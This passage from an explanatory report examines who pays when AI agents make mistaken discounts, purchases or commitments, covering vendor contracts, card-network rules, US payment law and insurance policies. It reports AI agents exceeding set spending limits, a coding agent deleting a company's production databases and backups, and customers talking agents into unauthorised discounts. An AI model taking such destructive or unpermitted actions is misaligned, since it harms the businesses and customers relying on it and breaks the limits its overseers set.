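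Anthropic and OpenAI both cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* confirms that OpenAI still used this period in May 2026. For a seller that pays $60,000 a year, the cap is $60,000 once it has been a customer for a year. If it pays monthly and the repeated error happens after three months, the cap is $15,000. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might help a customer who can show that OpenAI knew about a fault and ignored it. Anthropic has no such exception, though its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

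Several commentators describe twelve months' fees as the standard cap on an AI vendor's liability. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* both attribute this to *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock, March 2026), a report from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The report's summary argues more generally that vendors' caps and limited indemnities leave deployers exposed. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a commentary on the same report by the law firm Honigman, repeats the norm and adds that most such caps include indemnities. The caps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms do not. These sources repeat one finding, so they should not count as independent evidence.

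A liability cap of twelve months' fees was already the usual opening position in ordinary IT contracts before AI agents, and customers who negotiated often got a higher cap. Legal Evolution's 2022 data, which also came from TermScout, included 880 vendors' standard forms. Almost 97% of these had a cap, and 51% of those set it at twelve months' fees. Of the negotiated agreements, 39% ended at twelve months' fees, about 30% at a higher defined amount, and only 3.5% at a lower one.

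AI vendors seem to have kept this cap from ordinary software. In the data Mack reports, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors, but the figures cover caps of any size. The difference is small compared with the gap between that 81% and the 97% in TermScout's earlier sample, so we can probably infer little about AI from it. The difference in warranties is much larger and matters more, because a customer needs a breach before it can argue about the cap.

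Mondaq's *10 Critical Clauses for AI Vendor Contracts* gives the example of a service company that delivered AI-generated work containing an unsupported claim about regulatory compliance. The client faced penalties, and the AI vendor's liability limits left the service company to bear all the damages and costs.

### The cap as a price

The vendor has to charge for the risk it keeps under a cap, and the customer bears the rest. Even if the vendor were liable for every repeated error, an assumption that favors the seller, it would pay a $60,000 cap once every twenty years on average, or $3,000 a year. The seller would bear the other $97,000 of its $100,000 expected annual loss.

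With a $1 million cap, the vendor's expected cost would be $50,000 a year. The vendor would have to raise its fee from $60,000 to $107,000 to be no worse off, even without adding anything for legal costs or uncertainty. With no cap, it would expect to pay out $100,000 a year on a contract worth $60,000, so it would be reasonable for it to refuse.

Honigman sees tight liability caps as a sign that the vendor can't insure against its model's mistakes and is trying to pass that risk to its customers. Mack (2026), in *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure*, similarly argues that as insurers withdrew from AI risks, indemnities shrank and contracts took over part of the role of underwriting.

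A higher cap costs the vendor much less if it covers only failures that are clearly the vendor's. Suppose one in five repeated errors happens because the vendor's software ignores a limit, and the chance of this is 1% a year. Raising the cap from $60,000 to $1 million for these failures alone would cost the vendor an average of $9,400 a year, or about 16% of its fee. The vendor can also reduce that cost by testing its software, which the seller can't do.

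This calculation treats each customer's loss separately. If one bug disabled the limits for every customer, all the claims would arrive at once, and a vendor with 200 such customers could owe $200 million. Vendors therefore have good reason to insist on some cap even for their own mistakes, and perhaps on a combined cap for all customers.

### The vendor's insurance

A promise to pay $1 million is worth little from a start-up with $300,000 in the bank. An agreement can therefore require the vendor to carry insurance and to prove it with a certificate. Armilla's *Covering AI* reports that enterprise customers now demand such certificates from AI providers. Armilla sells this insurance, so it has an interest in reporting that demand, but asking for a certificate is sensible.

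Insurance does not raise the cap. If the vendor has a $5 million policy and a $60,000 cap, it still owes the seller at most $60,000. The seller should settle the cap first and then ask for enough insurance to match it.

Honigman warns that an insurance certificate alone is not enough, because the vendor's errors and omissions policy may exclude false statements by AI. The seller should ask to see the exclusions and ask whether the policy would pay if the agent quoted an unauthorised price. Some customers ask the vendor to add them to its policy as an "additional insured", but this does not cover them for losses the policy excludes.

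### Vendors that guarantee performance

Intercom advertises a "Million Dollar Guarantee" for Fin. Under the *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a dissatisfied new customer can cancel within 90 days and get its Fin fees back, up to $1 million. The customer must first have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations, and customers on start-up or promotional plans do not qualify. If the office-equipment seller spent its $60,000 evenly over the year, it could get back about $15,000. The guarantee does not cover the discounts Fin gave away in the meantime.

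Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* also describes a separate programme that pays customers $1 million if Fin's resolution rate does not reach 65%. It is open to customers in North America or Europe who have more than 250,000 conversations a month, use Fin with Intercom or Zendesk, and have not taken part in Fin's other promotions. The payment depends on how many problems Fin resolves, and a conversation in which someone asks for a discount and wrongly gets one may well count as resolved.

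Vendors are more willing to guarantee results they can measure and predict across many customers. Intercom can count resolutions on its own system, but it can't tell whether a 10% discount was a mistake unless the customer has told it the limit. Some vendors buy insurance to back their performance promises, though a customer would still have to check whether those promises cover mistaken commitments.

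### What to ask for instead

The seller has a better chance with a few narrow requests than with a demand for unlimited liability. One such request is for a separate, higher cap on liability for unauthorised commitments, such as $1 million for losses from any quote, refund or order outside the limits the seller has set. In Legal Evolution's data, fewer than 1% of customers' standard forms had a second cap for particular claims, but more than 32% of negotiated agreements did. Most of these second caps covered data, confidentiality and indemnities, so the parties would be adapting a familiar term, even if applying it to unauthorised commitments is new.

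The higher cap needs to come with a vendor warranty that the software will enforce the action limits, meaning the technical bounds on what the agent may do without approval. The warranty should apply regardless of what the model writes or how a customer persuades it. It should also cover the total across many orders, because a limit on each discount would not stop the agent from giving a permitted discount 5,000 times.

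Model changes are another gap. OpenAI has to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces the service's functionality. A customer then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. A new model that grants discounts more readily has not lost functionality, so this clause would not require OpenAI to announce it. Goryachev reports that buyers now ask for 30 to 60 days' notice before a vendor replaces the underlying model. A buyer could use that time to run its old customer conversations through the new model and compare the discounts.

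Buyers also ask for logs that record every step an agent took and which model version it used. For the copier, the log should show the price data the agent received, the discount limit in force and the quote it sent. Without this record, the seller can't prove whether the vendor's software ignored the limit or the seller's own price file was wrong. Because the vendor holds the logs, the agreement should require it to keep them for as long as the seller can bring a claim.

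Some buyers, according to Goryachev, want to be able to shut an agent down in under five minutes, or under one minute if it handles money. A fast shutdown limits losses only once someone has noticed the error. If the mistaken discount brings in 100 orders an hour, a five-minute delay costs about $3,300, but a day without noticing the error costs $960,000. An alert when discounts rise suddenly is therefore more valuable than a faster shutdown.

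The agreement should also require the vendor to restore the previous version of the agent and list every affected quote, so the seller can withdraw open offers. After the rollback, the vendor should still have to compensate the seller for orders already accepted.

The vendor has a serious objection to paying for the agent's mistakes. The deployer chooses what the agent may do and how much money is at stake, while the vendor may charge the same fee whether the agent sells staplers or copiers. If the vendor paid for every wrong discount, the deployer would also have less reason to keep its prices up to date. Intercom tells customers they must supply the guidance for its agent, Fin, and test it before it goes live.

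The objection is convincing when the mistake came from bad price data or overly broad permissions. It is weak when the deployer set a sensible limit and the vendor's software ignored it, or when the vendor changed the model without notice. Intercom also applies it too broadly by holding customers responsible for instructions that came from Intercom's templates or were generated by its AI. Customers can test these instructions, but Intercom is in a better position to know how they fail.

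Honigman believes that enterprise customers have more leverage than vendors usually admit. A customer paying $60,000 may have little leverage and have to choose between vendors' standard terms. If it can get only two changes, it should ask for the warranty on action limits and access to the logs. A vendor whose limits work gives up little by agreeing to either, so a refusal would be a warning that the limits may not work.

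### What the seller could recover

The table applies three sets of terms to the repeated error, which costs the seller $2 million. It assumes that the seller has paid a full year's fees, that the vendor can pay, and that the ignored limit would have prevented the whole loss.

| Terms | Seller's price file was wrong | Vendor's software ignored the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "As is" service, twelve-month cap | $0 | $0 |
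| Warranty that the service matches its documentation, twelve-month cap | $0 | Up to $60,000 (3%) |
| Warranty that action limits work, separate $1 million cap | $0 | Up to $1 million (50%) |

To get the $60,000, the seller has to prove that the documentation promised a working limit, that the limit failed, and that the loss is direct. If an arbitrator treats the missing $2 million as lost revenue, the seller may get nothing. Even if it wins, it bears $1.94 million, plus any legal costs it can't recover.

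The 100 separate errors cost $40,000 a year, which is under the cap. But the seller would have to identify a breach of contract that caused each $400 mistake, and a vendor that never warranted accuracy has not breached its contract merely because some quotes were wrong.

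## Working out who pays for a purchase the agent should not have made

When an agent buys something, the payment has often gone through before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent her card and asks it to buy a black office chair for at most $400. The agent could buy a grey chair for $380, pay $380 for a black chair that other shops sell for $300, ignore the limit and spend $650, or send $380 to a fake shop that never delivers.

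In all four cases the customer pays first, because the charge appears on her card. If she disputes it, the bank that issued her card may refund her and take the money back from the merchant through the merchant's payment processor. Payment firms call this a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence that the charge was proper. If the merchant has disappeared, its processor or the bank behind the processor usually takes the loss.

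| Error | Customer's loss | Where she can try to recover it | Who probably pays in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong item: a grey chair | The cost of returning it | Merchant's returns policy, agent's provider | Customer |
| Too high a price: $380 for a $300 chair | $80 | Merchant's returns policy, agent's provider | Customer |
| Beyond permission: a $650 chair | $250 more than she allowed | Card issuer, agent's provider | Unsettled |
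| Fraudulent seller: no chair | $380 | Card issuer | Processor, if the shop has gone |

Card disputes have traditionally involved criminal fraud, merchant error or buyer's remorse, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. The existing rules suit the fake shop well enough but not the grey chair, because the merchant described the chair correctly and delivered what the agent ordered. That dispute looks most like buyer's remorse, so the customer depends on the shop's returns policy or, in the EU and UK, on the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days.

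The agent's provider may have terms that rule out a claim against it, even though it is the obvious party to blame. OpenAI's rules for its agentic features seem to do this.

### How a signed payment permission works

The customer with the $650 chair has to show that she set a $400 limit. Her chat with the agent is poor evidence against the merchant, which never saw it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead has her sign her limits electronically, in a form that the other parties can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these signed permissions mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the customer won't be there to approve the final purchase, the process runs as follows:

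1. The agent drafts an "open" version of each mandate, which sets limits without naming a particular purchase. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* lists a budget, allowed payees and a range of dates among the limits that a Payment Mandate can carry.
2. A trusted screen, which no language model may run, shows the limits to the customer, and she signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
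3. The agent picks a chair, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the item and price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate. A hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item or price, ties both to that checkout.
5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate against the customer's limits before it releases any payment details. The card network may check it too.
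6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the customer's limits on what to buy, and its processor checks that the payment details are for this checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

All these checks must run in ordinary code, because AP2 treats a shopping agent built on a language model as a potential attacker. A $650 charge should fail at step 5.

The grey chair may pass every check. If the agent drafts "office chair, up to $400" and the customer signs without noticing that the colour is missing, the purchase is within her limits, and her signature becomes the merchant's best evidence against her. The $80 overpayment is also within those limits. When the customer is present, AP2 has her approve the finished checkout, so she can spot the wrong colour, though probably not the cheaper chair elsewhere.

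AP2 also doesn't determine who pays. Its stated aim is to provide "supporting evidence" that helps payment networks establish liability, and version 0.2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope. An earlier version had an illustrative liability table that, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, separated wrong items the user had approved from those the user had not. PayPal explains that the earlier mandates show card issuers that an agent was involved "without altering network flows". The card networks' own rules therefore still govern most disputes.

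### What the card networks have settled

Visa has the most explicit rules. It released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that for each agent transaction, Visa's rules now require identity checks and a token that substitutes for the card number. Visa's developer documentation adds a passkey linked to the customer's device and an encrypted copy of the payment instruction.

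*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the AI company TinyFish, quotes Visa's rule that the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Under that rule, the customer is responsible for the grey chair, as if she had chosen the wrong colour herself. The $650 chair is a harder case because Visa also requires the cardholder's instructions to be defined in advance. She can argue that her responsibility therefore ends at $400, but the issuer can reply that the quoted words contain no such exception.

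Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which identifies approved agents to merchants, should make that argument rare. FBT Gibbons reports that it rejects a payment beyond the customer's limits before authorisation. If an excessive payment still gets through, someone's check has failed, but it is unclear who owes the $250. The payment processor Worldpay says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that how the merchant, issuer and agent platform split liability is largely unresolved for disputes that go beyond plain fraud.

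Visa handles disputes over agents' purchases through its existing procedures. A customer who denies making an online purchase uses the same dispute category as before, according to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for an agent's mistake. Visa's rules call for order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but these record only what the agent bought, not how it interpreted the request.

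In April 2026, FBT Gibbons found no express rule about agents in Mastercard's public processing rules. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), Mastercard's Agent Pay programme issues tokens that work only for a specific agent, a set of merchants and a consent policy. Eco reads the programme as following the ordinary rules for token payments, under which the issuer bears fraud losses if the token was valid and the payment complied with the consent policy, and consumers keep their chargeback rights. This is a vendor's reading, and it doesn't settle who pays when there was no fraud. Mastercard acknowledges that a purchase made with valid credentials can still fail to match what the customer intended.

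OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, take a narrower approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases inside ChatGPT. Stripe issues a token that works only for one merchant and one cart total, so an agent with a token for a $380 cart can't spend $650. But the token wouldn't stop the agent from buying a grey chair instead of a black one at the same price. The merchant remains the seller of record, so it fulfils the order and, if the customer disputes the charge, faces the chargeback under her card network's rules.

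In tianpan.co's view, American Express has gone furthest on liability by promising to cover agent errors. The customer with the grey chair would be better off with that promise than with a signed mandate. Most of the industry has not made a similar promise. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports the company's warning that firms are launching agent payments without a way to resolve disputes about them. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the networks' public rules support the warning.

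### What US law treats as unauthorised

US consumers have a strong reason to call a bad purchase unauthorised, because the bank must then bear most of the loss. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. In an example from the law firm FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The firm thinks this payment may count as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access and set its general task.

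The regulation's official commentary supports that reading. If a consumer gives a relative a debit card and the relative spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Arguing that an AI agent is not a person wouldn't help a consumer, because if the agent is only a tool, she initiated the transfer herself.

The test for credit cards is different but no easier to meet. A charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it. For an unauthorised charge, the cardholder owes at most $50. Our customer gave the agent her card and now has a $650 chair, so she would probably fail both parts of the test.

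Fraud improves her position, though how much depends on what the fraudster did. If a seller tricks the agent into revealing her card details and then uses them, she can dispute the charge as unauthorised because a stranger made it. If the agent pays a fake shop, she has a weaker claim that the payment was unauthorised, but on a credit card she can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. With a debit card she may have to rely on the network's chargeback rules.

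Some payment methods have no chargebacks. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons points out that neither the customer nor the merchant has a right to reverse such a payment. Companies also have less protection than consumers, because Regulation E covers only personal and household accounts. A company whose agent overspends from its bank account depends largely on its contract with the bank.

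### Whether a merchant can refuse the agent

A customer can authorise an agent that the merchant doesn't allow. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 because the assistant in its Comet browser shopped on Amazon for users. Amazon relied on federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. In *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, Patel (2026) interpreted the order to mean that a merchant's ban overrides the user's permission.

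That reading is out of date because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken either law. The court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

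The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. Merchants can still restrict agents through their terms of service, so a shop that bans them may be able to cancel the chair order or close the customer's account. But the ban alone would not make her card payment unauthorised, because authorisation depends on the permission she gave.

### The permission that changed during the negotiation

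A customer's permission can also change while the agent is working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for a few days. Partway through, the owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-management system. The procurement agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000.

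With an assumed price of $18,000 and assumed days, the sequence looks like this:

| Day | Event | Limit in the company's system | Limit the agent uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Negotiation starts | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | Owner corrects the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | Agent accepts at $18,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The company probably owes the supplier $18,000, because the supplier could not have known that the agent's authority had shrunk. Reid and colleagues see the marketplace's dispute process as the practical recourse. The company gets the servers, so if it needed only $10,000 worth and can resell the rest for half of what it paid, it loses $4,000.

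A check on day 4 would have compared $18,000 with $10,000 and stopped the deal before the supplier relied on it. The check is reliable only if it is in the software that sends the acceptance and that software reads the current limit each time. If the software used even an hour-old copy of the limit, the owner's correction would have no effect for an hour.

A signed mandate would not solve this problem by itself. If the owner had signed one for $20,000 on day 1, lowering the limit in the company's system would not change the mandate, and a payment of $18,000 would still be allowed. The owner would also have to cancel the mandate with the credential provider, if the provider supports that. A short expiry would help, because if the mandate had lasted only a day, the agent would have needed a new signature, at the new limit, before it could pay.

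A confirmation step would show the owner the price and terms before the agent accepts. Even an owner who had never noticed the mistyped limit would probably have questioned a price of $18,000 when expecting to spend $10,000. But someone has to be available to answer, so Reid and colleagues suggest human review for purchases above a set value.

If the marketplace allowed a 24-hour cooling-off period, the owner could cancel the purchase on day 5 and owe nothing, provided someone had told the owner about it. The supplier would have to hold the stock and delay shipping for a day, and might raise its prices to cover the risk of cancellations. The supplier or the marketplace would also have to agree to the cooling-off period in advance, whereas the buyer can check the limit at the moment of commitment without anyone's agreement and with almost no delay.

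## Checking whether the insurance a company already has will pay

If the office-equipment seller has to honour a mistaken discount and its vendor owes it little or nothing, it will then turn to its insurance. A company like this might hold five kinds of policy, most of them written without AI agents in mind. Each pays only after a particular kind of event, so the seller should check whether the mistake counts as that kind of event before it reads the exclusions.

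The table runs the same loss through all five. The seller's agent mistakenly offers a $4,000 copier for $3,600, and 5,000 customers accept.

| Policy | What triggers payment | The mistaken discount | A related loss it might cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, or a listed wrong such as defamation | Not covered | A fire caused by the agent's unsafe wiring advice |
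| Errors and omissions | A claim over a mistake in the company's paid services | Usually not covered | Damages for a misleading statement |
| Cyber | A security or data breach | Not covered | The cost of investigating a hacker who changed the agent's settings |
| Crime | Theft or fraud | Not covered | Money sent to a fraudster |
| Directors' and officers' | A claim against the company's leaders over how they ran it | Not covered | A shareholder's lawsuit over the $2 million loss |

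These are the likely results under typical wordings. Policies of the same kind differ a lot, especially errors and omissions policies.

### General liability

Many US insurers base their general liability policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The 2013 edition of the main form appears in a specimen policy that opens with ISO's *Common Policy Conditions* (1998). Under Coverage A, the insurer pays damages that the insured company legally owes because of "bodily injury" or "property damage", neither of which a mistaken discount causes.

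Coverage B applies to "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and copying someone else's advertising idea but not charging the wrong price. An older edition of the form, in PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form* (2008), also excludes most breaches of contract and injury arising from "the wrong description of the price" in the company's advertisement.

A private quote from an agent may not be an advertisement, which PropertyCasualty360 (2018) defines as a notice "broadcast or published to the general public or specific market segments". The price exclusion might therefore not apply, but that would not help the seller, because a mistaken quote is still not one of the wrongs the coverage lists.

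### Errors and omissions

Errors and omissions policies seem more likely to pay because they cover financial loss without injury. Corvus' *Smart Tech E&O Coverage Endorsement*, a specimen wording from a US insurer, covers damages and defence costs for claims over mistakes in technology or professional services, but only if the company performs those services for others for payment. A consultancy whose agent gives a client bad advice would meet that condition. The seller probably would not, because its customers pay for copiers, not quotes.

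The Corvus wording also covers mistakes involving "Technology Products", which include computer hardware and peripherals that the company sells, so a networked copier may well count. But the mistake has to make the product fail to perform as intended, and selling a copier too cheaply doesn't affect how it works.

Suppose the seller finds a broader policy that treats its sales advice as a service. It still has to get past exclusions like these from the Corvus wording:

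- **Contracts:** breach of any "contract, warranty, guarantee or promise".
- **Prices:** an "inaccurate, inadequate, or incomplete description of the price" of goods or services.
- **Discounts:** price discounts "given in excess of a total contract or expected amount".
- **Incentives:** "discounts, coupons, prizes, awards, or other incentives offered by the Insured", which do not count as damages.

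The discount exclusion seems aimed at promotions that more customers take up than the company planned for. An agent that repeats one discount 5,000 times creates a similar situation. The price exclusion also removes cover for defence costs, so the seller would have to pay its own lawyers.

The contract exclusion has two relevant exceptions. The first is for liability the company would have had even without the contract, if the policy would otherwise have insured it. The second is for an unintentional breach of a written contract to provide the insured services or products. This second exception won't help a seller that sees the mistaken price and refuses to deliver, because that breach is deliberate. It also doesn't extend to indemnities, so a seller that promised to cover its AI vendor's losses would have to pay them itself.

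### Why the legal basis of the claim matters

The first exception creates the central difficulty in insuring mistaken commitments. A policy may cover damages for a misleading statement but not the cost of honouring a bargain, even if both result from the same error. The copier can produce any of these losses:

| What happens | The seller's loss | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller honours the $3,600 price | $400 of revenue | No claim against the seller, so a liability policy does not apply |
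| The seller refuses, and the customer pays $4,000 elsewhere and sues | $400 in damages for breach of contract | The contract exclusion applies |
| The agent wrongly describes a rebate, and the customer passes up a rival's price of $3,850 | $150 in damages for a misleading statement | Possibly covered, if the policy has no price exclusion |

Errors and omissions policies are meant to cover cases like the third, where the seller owes the money because it was careless. In the first two, it owes the money only because it made a contract.

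The difference is large when the agent repeats the error. If 5,000 customers each lost $150 because of the false rebate, the seller would owe $750,000. A policy that covered the statements and treated them as one claim would pay $725,000 after the $25,000 deductible. If the agent had instead made 5,000 binding offers, the seller would lose $2 million and the same policy might pay nothing.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* falls on the side of this line that favours the insured company, because the award was for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a contract. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes the tribunal as having ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot invented. That description would help an insurer, because it makes the award sound like the cost of performing a contract. Even with the award correctly described, the Corvus price exclusion might well apply, since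 the chatbot had misdescribed when a passenger could get a lower fare.

Insurers have a good reason to exclude discounts. If a policy covered them, a seller with slow sales could let its agent offer everyone 10% off, keep the extra customers and claim the lost revenue from the insurer. The insurer would struggle to tell a mistaken discount from one that the seller merely regretted. This reason is weaker when the seller had set a discount limit in advance and its logs show that the agent exceeded it. Insurers can use that evidence under policies written for AI errors, but older exclusions apply whether or not the company authorised the discount.

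Insurance policies often exclude contractual liability. According to The Hartford's *Technology Errors and Omissions Insurance*, many such policies don't cover actions that breach a contract. CA/Browser Forum's *Security Failure* (2014), a policy wording posted on an industry mailing list, excludes "Amounts You agree to pay pursuant to a contract", including penalties.

Not every policy has these exclusions. At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance* advertises a policy for technology companies with no exclusion for breach of warranties or guarantees. The policy also counts service credits as damages if the company issues them to settle a claim, so a seller can reasonably ask an insurer to treat refunds similarly.

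A refund exclusion also doesn't necessarily defeat every claim that involves customers' money. According to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Justices Affirm AIG, Chubb Coverage for Genworth Deals* (2026), Delaware's top court upheld cover for part of Genworth Financial's settlements with customers over higher premiums, although the insurers had argued that an exclusion for premiums and returned premiums applied. The ruling concerned that policy and those settlements, so it gives only modest support to a seller whose policy expressly excludes discounts.

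The Corvus wording also may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. It covers mistakes by the insured company "or any person for whom the Insured is legally liable", and an AI agent is not a person. Ropes & Gray warns that such wordings are written for human decision-makers and may not clearly cover a system acting alone. The seller's best reply to the insurer is that the agent is a tool, so its mistakes are the seller's own, even if the seller would do better in a dispute with a customer by treating the agent like a salesperson.

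### Cyber

A cyber policy usually pays after a security breach or a leak of personal data. The copier discount didn't result from a break-in to the seller's systems, and the agent had permission to send quotes. Ropes & Gray concludes that a chatbot's false statement will not usually trigger cyber cover.

The PocketOS incident is a closer case. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the software company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, and there was no attacker or malware.

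Cyber policies are meant to cover the kind of harm PocketOS suffered, but many require an intruder, and PocketOS's agent was using access it had been given. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, which might be enough for a company in PocketOS's position. The copier seller's agent also used access it had been given, but the seller has no plausible cyber claim even under that extension, because its systems kept working and its data was intact.

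*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording in response to AI agents rather than adding exclusions. Reuters spoke to eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts, in August 2026. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerged, and MSIG expected to keep reviewing its policy language.

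The clarifications mainly help with familiar losses that AI makes worse, such as a hacker using AI to steal data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and may involve no unauthorised use of credentials. Reuters gave the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws. The agent could exploit a flaw itself and expose sensitive data, even though the company initially authorised the agent's access.

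Reuters also reported that some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. The copier discount fits that description because the seller installed the agent to quote prices. If a hacker had raised the agent's discount limit, the seller would have a security breach to report, and the policy would probably cover the investigation. The seller would still need a clause that covers revenue lost on completed sales.

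A customer who talks an agent into an 80% discount is harder to classify. The customer has manipulated the software, as a hacker might, but did so through a chat window that the company opened to the public. An insurer could reasonably argue that this access was authorised.

Some cyber insurers are also setting sublimits for AI losses, meaning lower maximums within the overall policy limit. In April 2026 the Financial Times cited brokers and documents indicating that policy wordings from QBE and Beazley would cap payouts for particular AI losses at roughly 10% of the policy's value, according to Life Insurance International. QBE's cap applied to "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to avoid paying for their own. A $5 million policy would pay only about $250,000 (5%) for this. Beazley's cap applied to AI losses from regulatory breaches.

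QBE replied that it was "not retreating" from AI risks and that such changes improved protection for specific new exposures. It also said the core policy still fully covers an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said its wording was still in development and was not in any active policy.

QBE's defence is fair if the policy would otherwise have paid nothing for LLMjacking, but if the old wording would have paid in full, the $250,000 sublimit is a cut. Brokers and lawyers for policyholders worried that insurers would later extend these limits to other AI losses. With a 10% sublimit, the seller's $1 million policy would pay at most $100,000 towards a $2 million error, if it covered the error at all.

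These terms vary between insurers. In Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, the London broker Daniel Winn said some cyber insurers offered AI cover up to the full policy limit, while one or two others capped it at around £250,000.

### Crime

A crime policy covers money or property that a company loses through dishonest acts, such as theft by an employee or a forged payment instruction. The 5,000 copier buyers accepted an ordinary discount in good faith, so none of them stole anything. A customer who invents a story to get a coupon does act dishonestly, but the seller would have to show that the lie was a kind of fraud the policy names.

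Crime cover is more relevant when an agent makes payments. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and persuades the seller's AI purchasing agent to send $50,000 to a new bank account. Companies can often add "social engineering" cover for payments made because of a trick, but the usual wording describes a deceived employee, so an insurer could object that the fraudster deceived only software.

Insurers have already had to consider a similar change in fraud. Criminals used deepfake video to impersonate the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, and obtained about $25 million. Ropes & Gray warns that such losses fall into gaps between crime, cyber and social engineering cover, and that older policies were written for hacked email accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now confirm that instructions sent through deepfakes trigger their fraud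 cover. This helps a company when AI deceives an employee, but a company whose AI agent is deceived needs different policy wording.

### Directors' and officers'

A directors' and officers' policy pays when someone makes a claim against a company's leaders for how they managed it. Customers who want their copiers at $3,600 will claim against the company, and the directors will not owe them anything personally. Some policies for private companies also cover claims against the company itself, but they commonly exclude contract debts.

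The policy could still matter after the repeated error if a shareholder sued the directors for letting an agent grant discounts without a working limit, or for telling investors that every quote was checked. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* lists lawsuits over misstatements about AI capabilities among the claims directors already face. The policy might pay for the directors' defence and a settlement, but it would not refund the $2 million the company lost on copiers.

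### Silent coverage and its limits

Silent coverage means that a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI. Suppose the seller's AI agent tells a customer to run a large copier from a cheap extension lead, and the lead starts a fire. An older general liability policy would probably cover the damage just as if an employee had given the advice, because it covers property damage and doesn't exclude damage caused by software.

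About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered losses from hacking that they had not priced in, and they responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons expects the same pattern with AI, but faster.

Ropes & Gray points out that when a policy doesn't mention AI, a company may wrongly assume that it has cover, or wrongly assume that it doesn't and never make a valid claim. Such a policy covers an AI agent's mistake only if the loss otherwise fits its terms. A general liability policy that doesn't mention AI, for example, would not cover a discount an agent offered by mistake, because it would not cover one from a human salesperson either.

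### The ISO exclusions

In January 2026 ISO's first generative AI exclusions for general liability became available. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. The wording in PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gives three forms:

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
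| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

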